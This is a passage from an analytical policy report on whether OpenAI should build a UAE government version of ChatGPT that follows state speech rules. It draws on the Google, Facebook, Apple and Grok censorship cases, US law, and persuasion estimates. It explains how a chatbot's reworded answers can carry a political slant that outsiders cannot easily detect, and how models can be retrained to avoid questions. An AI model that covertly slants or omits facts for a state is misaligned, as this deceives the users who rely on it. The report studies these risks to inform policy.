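None of these experiments took place in an Arab country. Nearly all the participants lived in democracies, where someone who hears a one-sided account of a policy will probably hear the other side within days. Emirati media must respect state policy, so users there would hear a slanted answer contradicted less often, and its effect might fade more slowly.

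The effect might also be smaller to begin with. Residents already hear the official account on television and at school, and a chatbot cannot persuade people of what they already believe. Republicans in Fisher's study barely changed their views on conservative topics when they talked to the conservative chatbot, presumably for this reason. Most people in the UAE are foreigners, who can follow news from home in their own languages and may never have thought much about the monarchy.

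There is less evidence from countries with controlled media, and most of it isn't about chatbots. Waight and colleagues studied what models write about governments but not how it affects readers. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China about their trust in officials and the Communist Party. Such a survey can't easily show whether a chatbot changes users' trust, because people who already trust the government may prefer a domestic chatbot. Some respondents may also hesitate to admit distrust, even anonymously.

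A change of textbooks in Chinese schools provides a better test. The new books reached different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. Davide Cantoni and colleagues later surveyed students at Peking University and found that those who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets. Years of compulsory lessons involve far more exposure than occasional questions to a chatbot, but the study shows that state-approved material can shift opinion even where people already hear the official view from many other sources.

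In a second Chinese experiment, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. Students who were also temporarily encouraged to visit foreign news sites kept reading them afterwards, and their views changed. Residents of the UAE can compare a ministry's chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, but this experiment suggests that few would do so unless prompted.

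### How many people it might affect

Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the UAE used AI tools at the end of 2025, the highest share of any country. That is at least five million people, but most of them presumably use global products. How many would encounter the UAE version depends on where the government deployed it.

Civil servants would be the most exposed, because they could use the chatbot daily. Far more people use public services, but few of their questions, such as which form to fill in to renew a residence permit, leave room for a political line. Pupils might also use the chatbot, because the November agreement covers education and government schools began teaching AI from kindergarten upwards in the 2025–26 school year. A chatbot that explained history or civics to them would be the closest parallel to the Chinese textbooks.

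A rough calculation gives an idea of scale for the civil servants. The number who would cross from one side of an issue to the other is

N × q × (Φ(d) − ½)

where N is the number of users, q is the share who ask about the issue, and d is the shift in standard deviations. Φ(d) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point d standard deviations above its middle. The formula assumes that opinion follows a bell curve and that users start out evenly divided.

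Suppose that 100,000 government employees use the chatbot and a fifth of them ask about a particular policy in a given month. Both figures are assumptions. A d of 0.2 is about midway between the two effects of deliberate framing that Shu and colleagues measured. Φ(0.2) is 0.579, which is 7.9 points above an even split, so about 1,600 of the 20,000 who asked would change sides. If only a third of the shift remained a month later, as in Lin's experiment, d would be 0.067 and the number would fall to about 530. If a million users behaved the same way, both results would be ten times as large.

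The estimate could easily be too high. Many officials already know the policies they ask about, whereas Shu's readers were considering strikes and protests from long before most of them were born. The estimate also assumes an even split of opinion, which produces the most converts. If 90 per cent of users already agreed with the government, the same shift would at first win over about 600 people instead of 1,600.

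The estimate could also be too low, because it counts one policy and one exposure. Regular users might ask about dozens of policies a year and receive the same slant each time, and conversation seems to influence people more than the short texts Shu used. Officials also pass on what they read, so a slanted summary in a minister's briefing can affect a decision without changing the opinion of the official who put it there.

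The formula also does not count people who keep their opinion but never learn a relevant fact. A civil servant who supports a housing programme and asks the chatbot how it is going might support it just as much after reading about its delays, but could then do something about them.

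## Whether complying with state speech rules serves users better than refusing

Kwon has publicly made OpenAI's case for working with governments, which holds only if a restricted American chatbot leaves people better informed than whatever would replace it. American firms have faced similar choices before, mostly with search engines and social networks. Their experience gives some support for staying in a country, but very little evidence that staying makes its government more tolerant.

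### Google's two attempts in China

Until 2006 Google served China from abroad. The state's filters made the site slow and often cut the connection when someone searched for a forbidden term. To run a faster site inside the country, Google had to censor the results itself, and in January 2006 it launched Google.cn on those terms. According to ITPro's *Timeline*, Google warned that if it could not achieve its aims it would "not hesitate to reconsider our approach to China". It kept Gmail out of the country so that the police could not demand messages from servers there.

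Google.cn returned nothing for some sensitive keywords. For others, it returned a filtered list with a notice at the bottom. The notice, which the Internet Governance Project quotes, attributed the missing results to local law and regulation. It didn't identify the missing pages, but people could learn from it that there was something to look for elsewhere.

In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack from China, aimed partly at the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. It acknowledged in a statement that this might mean closing its Chinese site and offices (The Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010)). In March it began sending mainland users to its uncensored Hong Kong site, and wrote that the Chinese government had called self-censorship "a non-negotiable legal requirement"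 during their talks (Google, 2010). A Chinese official accused Google of breaking a "written promise", and the White House was disappointed that the two sides had not agreed, according to PBS's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010). By June officials were threatening to revoke Google's licence, so it replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site (Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010)).

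Few people in mainland China gained much from Google's uncensored site, because state filters still cut the connection when they searched for sensitive terms. In 2012 Google began to warn users which words would trigger the filters, but it dropped the warnings within months. In 2014 China blocked nearly all of Google's services. Google handled roughly a third of Chinese searches before it left, and most of those users moved to Baidu, which also censors.

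Chinese users' losses from Google's withdrawal were mostly not political. When the journal *Nature* surveyed Chinese scientists in early 2010, 84 per cent said that losing Google would hamper their research. A chemist in Wuhan who used Google to find papers, for example, lost a research tool and did not gain much free expression from the company's stand.

Microsoft still operates its search engine, Bing, in China. In 2023 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Bing's rules for political censorship were broader than Baidu's and affected more results. Bing therefore did not give Chinese users a more open alternative to Baidu for political searches. An American company can evidently be more cautious than a local one, perhaps because it is less sure what officials will tolerate.

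Google considered returning to China with Dragonfly, a search app its engineers worked on from 2017 that would have removed blocked sites and refused some queries. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018. It reported that the app would tell users when results were missing, as Google.cn had, but also that a prototype linked searches to phone numbers. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argued that the app could answer well over 99 per cent of queries. In July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had terminated the project, and it has not announced another.

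Pichai's figure was probably right, but people disagree about these cases because the one per cent of queries that a censored search engine can't serve may cover most of what a citizen needs to know to judge the government. The Chinese government did not relax its demands during the four years when Google complied or the eight years before Dragonfly became public. If the reports of the prototype are accurate, users would have given up more privacy on Google's return than they did in 2006.

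### Facebook's bargain in Vietnam

The Vietnamese government put pressure on Facebook before the company agreed to censor posts. State-owned telecom companies took Facebook's local servers offline in early 2020, according to two people at the company cited in Reuters' *Facebook agreed to censor posts after Vietnam slowed traffic, say sources* (2020). These servers keep temporary copies of popular content close to users. Without them, every request had to travel through international cables, which slowed Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram and eventually affected other internet traffic in the country (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The disruption lasted about seven weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

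Vietnam's government wanted Facebook to restrict far more "anti-state" posts. Facebook had removed some before but had reportedly resisted requests to block others. This time it agreed, and the servers came back online. One source told Reuters that this did not mean Facebook would obey every request. Facebook said it had acted so that its services would "remain available and usable for millions of people in Vietnam".

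Facebook told the people whose posts it restricted. When it hid two stories in Vietnam by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, it sent the page's administrator a message saying it had limited access "due to local legal restrictions". Readers abroad could still see both stories (Radio Free Asia's *RFA Posts Citing Critics of Vietnam Government Cut From Facebook*). Vietnamese readers who had never seen the posts would not have known they were missing. But Facebook also publishes how many items it restricts in each country, and its figure for Vietnam rose from 77 in the second half of 2019 to 834 in the first half of 2020.

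The bargain did not last long. In November 2020 Reuters reported that the government had asked for more restrictions that August and threatened to shut Facebook down when the company refused. In 2023 The Washington Post reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, kept an internal list of Communist Party officials whom Vietnamese users should not criticise. Meta had not told users about the list. A decree in force since December 2024 requires platforms to remove illegal content within 24 hours of a request and to verify their users' identities.

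Facebook remains available in Vietnam, where it had roughly 65 million users in 2020. They could still read much there that state newspapers would never print. On information alone, compliance probably served them better than a shutdown would have, but it also showed the government that slowing Facebook's servers worked.

### Apple and xAI

Apple's AI features in China are the closest American precedent for the UAE version, since a state's speech rules have shaped the product from the start. Elsewhere, Apple Intelligence, a set of tools for writing, summarising and editing photos, can pass harder requests to ChatGPT. China doesn't permit that, so Apple needed local partners. By February 2025, Alibaba was building on-device software to analyse and modify Apple's models and filter their output, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025).

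Chinese regulators test AI models before release. *Apple Intelligence must pass China's AI censorship test* (Milan, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that regulators ask a model 2,000 questions designed to draw out forbidden material, and that it must refuse at least 95 per cent. Companies must update the questions at least once a month, and specialised agencies prepare models for the test. Because the test counts refusals, it gives companies more reason to block questions than to write smooth official answers, and users can at least notice when a question is blocked.

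China's internet regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026. In August, Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own AI model for China with Alibaba's support, rather than just using a partner's model. That would make Apple the first foreign company with approval to offer its own AI model there, although it was unclear which tasks Apple's model would handle and which the Chinese models would (The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*). The government must also approve later updates to the models, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

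Apple has since confirmed a public launch in December 2026. *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple's own models will run most features and that users can consult Alibaba's Qwen inside the voice assistant Siri. As of 2 December, developers had tested the features, but Apple had not released them to the public. iPhones sold in mainland China will download a content filter and keep the Chinese version even when their owners travel, according to *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (MacDailyNews, 2026).

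Apple's arrangement is stricter than Facebook's in one respect, because the filter stays with the phone. Facebook hid posts only inside Vietnam, but a student who takes a phone from Shanghai to Toronto takes the filter along. Coverage of the launch mentions no notice telling users when the filter has changed or blocked something. Such notice matters more for Apple than for most companies because its tools also summarise people's own emails. If the filter applies to summaries, it could remove a sentence that a friend wrote.

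Apple's compliance will do little to inform Chinese users about politics, because they could already use Qwen and its competitors on any phone. It gives them convenience and helps Apple compete with Huawei, which has offered AI features for longer. OpenAI has a better argument than Apple, because it would bring its own most capable models to the Emirati government.

In July 2025 xAI's Grok, which had not been adjusted for Turkey, produced insults against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. A court in Ankara ordered a block on some of this content but not the whole chatbot, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor who tracks such orders, put the number of posts at about 50.

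xAI responded that it had acted to ban hate speech and that it trains a model that "only seeks the truth", according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Grok was also praising Hitler that week, so the statement reveals little about how xAI regarded the Turkish complaint. It has announced neither a Turkish version nor a notice for Turkish users.

Two months later, a Turkish court also ordered a block on Grok's account on the social network X, citing national security and public order (Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*). The order did not cover the chatbot built into X, which answers people privately. The Turkish news site Bianet reported that X had not yet enforced the order and that nobody had implemented the July one either. As of early December 2026, there is no known later report of either block taking effect. A company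 can thus sometimes ignore an order and stay in the country, at least for a while, but this is risky because Turkey has blocked many websites and platforms.

Other American companies also sell governments "sovereign AI", but they mostly offer infrastructure. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the main programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they offered local data centres, control over data and ways to run models inside a country. Nvidia had led or supported such data centres in 25 countries by June 2026. Apart from Apple's, no American product of 2025 or 2026 appears to have been publicly confirmed as a national version built around a state's political speech rules.

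### Why a reworded answer leaves no gap

Critics of Google and Facebook could check what the companies had removed. Search results have web addresses, so a researcher can run the same search in Shanghai and Hong Kong and record which results are missing. A hidden Facebook post has an author who knows it existed, and readers abroad can often still open it. Someone can count such removals, publish the total and ask the company to explain it. Even Grok's replies on X were public posts with addresses, so Akdeniz could count them.

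A chatbot composes a private answer when the user asks, so there is no original from which a censor deleted a sentence. If the answer describes a policy as "ambitious" where another version of the chatbot would have written "delayed", nobody has removed anything. There is also no author to complain, and the next person to ask will get different words.

Researchers can still find a slant, but they have to do it statistically. Suppose that judges rate how favourable each answer is to the government, without knowing which version wrote it. Let d be the difference between the average ratings of two versions, in standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, researchers need about

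n = 15.7 / d²

answers from each version. If d is 0.2, that is about 390 answers from each. If d is 0.1, it is about 1,570. One missing link, by contrast, takes one comparison to find.

Omitted facts are easier to detect than a change of tone. If the global version mentioned a political trial in 12 of 20 answers and the UAE version mentioned it in one of 20, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. But researchers would need access to both versions and would have to know about the trial already. A resident who doesn't know about the trial has no reason to check whether the answers leave it out.

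A chatbot that tells users when it has left something out provides part of what Google's notice did, but this disclosure doesn't show how speech rules affect the wording of its answers. Outsiders could monitor search engines and social networks fairly well and would find it much harder to monitor this chatbot, so the record of those companies may make compliance look safer than it is for a chatbot.

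### What American law asks of the companies

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, sent a warning letter to more than a dozen technology companies. He wrote that censoring Americans or weakening their security to satisfy a foreign government might break the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC named two British laws and the European Union's Digital Services Act as sources of pressure. The recipients included Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, but CyberInsider, an online security site, does not list OpenAI among them.

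The letter was unusual for the FTC, which mostly handles domestic matters. The agency's press release put privacy first, but Ferguson devoted most of the letter to censorship, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed. According to *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, he was concerned that policies designed for foreign rules could limit what Americans can say and read. For instance, a company might apply the strictest country's rules everywhere because one policy is cheaper to run than many.

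Ferguson's argument is, if anything, a reason for OpenAI to build a separate UAE version, because restrictions confined to the UAE do not affect American consumers, while a change to the global model might. His argument would apply if an Emirati slant appeared in the version Americans use, or if OpenAI trained one cautious model for everybody. His letter also creates no new law and only gives notice of how the agency may interpret existing law.

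The same ban could in principle protect people abroad. Since 2006 the FTC has been able to act against deception in foreign commerce when important parts of the conduct take place in the United States. OpenAI promises consumers that localization will not alter the balance of facts. If its staff in California trained the UAE's consumer version of ChatGPT to follow a political line while that promise stood, the FTC might have a case. The agency has shown no sign of pursuing one, and the promise does not cover a chatbot run by a ministry.

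US trade policy favours selling American AI abroad. On 23 July 2025, the day he signed the order on "woke AI", President Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Selected companies can get help through federal loans and diplomacy. One stated purpose is to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. The order requires participants to obey export controls, but it sets no standard for what an exported model may say about the country it is sold to.

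No American law appears to forbid a company from tailoring a model's politics for users abroad. Export controls cover who gets advanced chips and how they might use them militarily. Congress has considered a more relevant bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, which Representative Chris Smith introduced repeatedly from 2006 onwards in response to the conduct of Google, Yahoo and others in China, but no version became law. Early versions would have required search companies to tell the US government which terms they filtered for repressive states.

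A ban on meeting foreign governments' requests might not survive in court either. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by activists who accused Baidu of hiding pro-democracy writing from American users at China's request. The judge treated the ranking of search results as an editorial choice protected by the First Amendment. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. A duty to disclose the requests would probably be easier to defend than a ban, and it would address the problem that outsiders cannot tell when an answer has been reworded.

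### What a refused government would do

If OpenAI turned the UAE down, the country could use its own weaker models, ask another American company or a Chinese one, or adapt an open-weight model.

Chinese open-weight models get the most attention in this argument, and G42 already knows how to build on Qwen. Such a model would come with Beijing's restrictions on subjects like Taiwan and Tiananmen, but an Emirati ministry cares more about other subjects, and the restrictions can be changed. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Trainers in Abu Dhabi could use the same methods to make a model avoid questions it would otherwise answer.

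The warning that refusal would drive the UAE to China leaves out the easiest substitute, which is an American open-weight model. OpenAI itself published two in August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone modify them. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Nvidia promotes its Nemotron models to governments as a way to build systems that reflect local languages, cultures and regulations.

The Emirati government would also risk its supply of American chips if it switched to a Chinese model over a chatbot's tone. A free Chinese model would be more tempting to a country without a similar chip deal, in Central Asia or much of Africa.

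The substitutes all lag behind the best closed models, and somebody has to maintain them. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the big American companies' sovereignty packages often rearrange a country's dependence on those companies instead of ending it. They see this as a problem for the customer and recommend open-source AI partly for that reason. But the same dependence is useful to someone who worries about a political line, because a ministry that wants OpenAI's best model has a reason to accept OpenAI's conditions.

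OpenAI could comply in part, supplying the dialect, the permit rules and even the omissions that Emirati law requires, but refusing to supply the political line. The government might then add the line itself with an instruction, as OpenAI's rules allow, or train it into a weaker open-weight model. Either would take effort, and OpenAI's engineers would not have done the work. Facebook turned down the second round of demands in Vietnam and was not shut out. But its 65 million users gave it bargaining power, and a tool for civil servants would not have a comparable user base.

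### What evidence would settle it

Much depends on how likely the government is to block a company that refuses. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten important facts about some public matter, and a consumer ChatGPT that complies with local law gives users seven of them and a notice about the rest. If OpenAI refuses to comply and the state blocks it, nine in ten users move to a local chatbot that gives five facts, and the tenth finds a way to the full version. Users then get 5.5 facts on average, so compliance serves them better. If OpenAI refuses and the state does nothing, everyone gets all ten facts, so refusing serves them better.

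If p is the chance of a block, refusal gives users 10 − 4.5p facts on average. When p is two-thirds, that equals the seven facts they would get if OpenAI complied. On these numbers, OpenAI should comply only if it thinks a block is more likely than that. China eventually blocked Google, while Turkey's orders against Grok seem to have had no effect. The UAE has blocked WhatsApp calls for years, even though WhatsApp is one of the most popular apps in the country, so a threat from its regulator would be credible.

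The calculation treats every fact as equally important and leaves out the notice, which would lead some people to look further. It also doesn't fit a ministry's chatbot very well. Refusing to build one would leave consumer ChatGPT available unless the government retaliated. Officials could keep using it where their employer allowed it, but they would miss out on a better tool for their work.

Researchers could replace the invented numbers with real ones by asking several systems the same few hundred questions in Arabic and English. They would test the UAE version, the global version from inside and outside the country, and the most likely substitutes, such as Jais or a version of Qwen adapted for the Gulf. Judges who did not know which system wrote each answer would record which facts it included, what it got wrong, and whether a notice marked any omissions.

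Such a test would measure the chatbots' answers but not their effect on users. To measure that effect, the researchers could randomly assign each volunteer one of the chatbots for a month and then quiz them on public affairs. Some volunteers should get no chatbot, because people who lose ChatGPT may go back to newspapers or ask a colleague. Recruiting Emiratis and former UAE residents who live abroad would be safer, but their results would be only a rough guide because they can check answers more freely than people in the UAE.

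No company that has complied with a state's speech rules is known to have published a study like this. Google could have compared what its Chinese users learned between 2006 and 2010 with what Baidu's users learned, and Facebook could have surveyed Vietnamese users before and after the 2020 agreement. Both companies justified staying by saying it benefited users, but their figures were about access. If volunteers with an untuned substitute did as well on the quiz as those with the UAE version, OpenAI could still defend the project for its better Arabic and faster permits, but not as a way to keep people informed.
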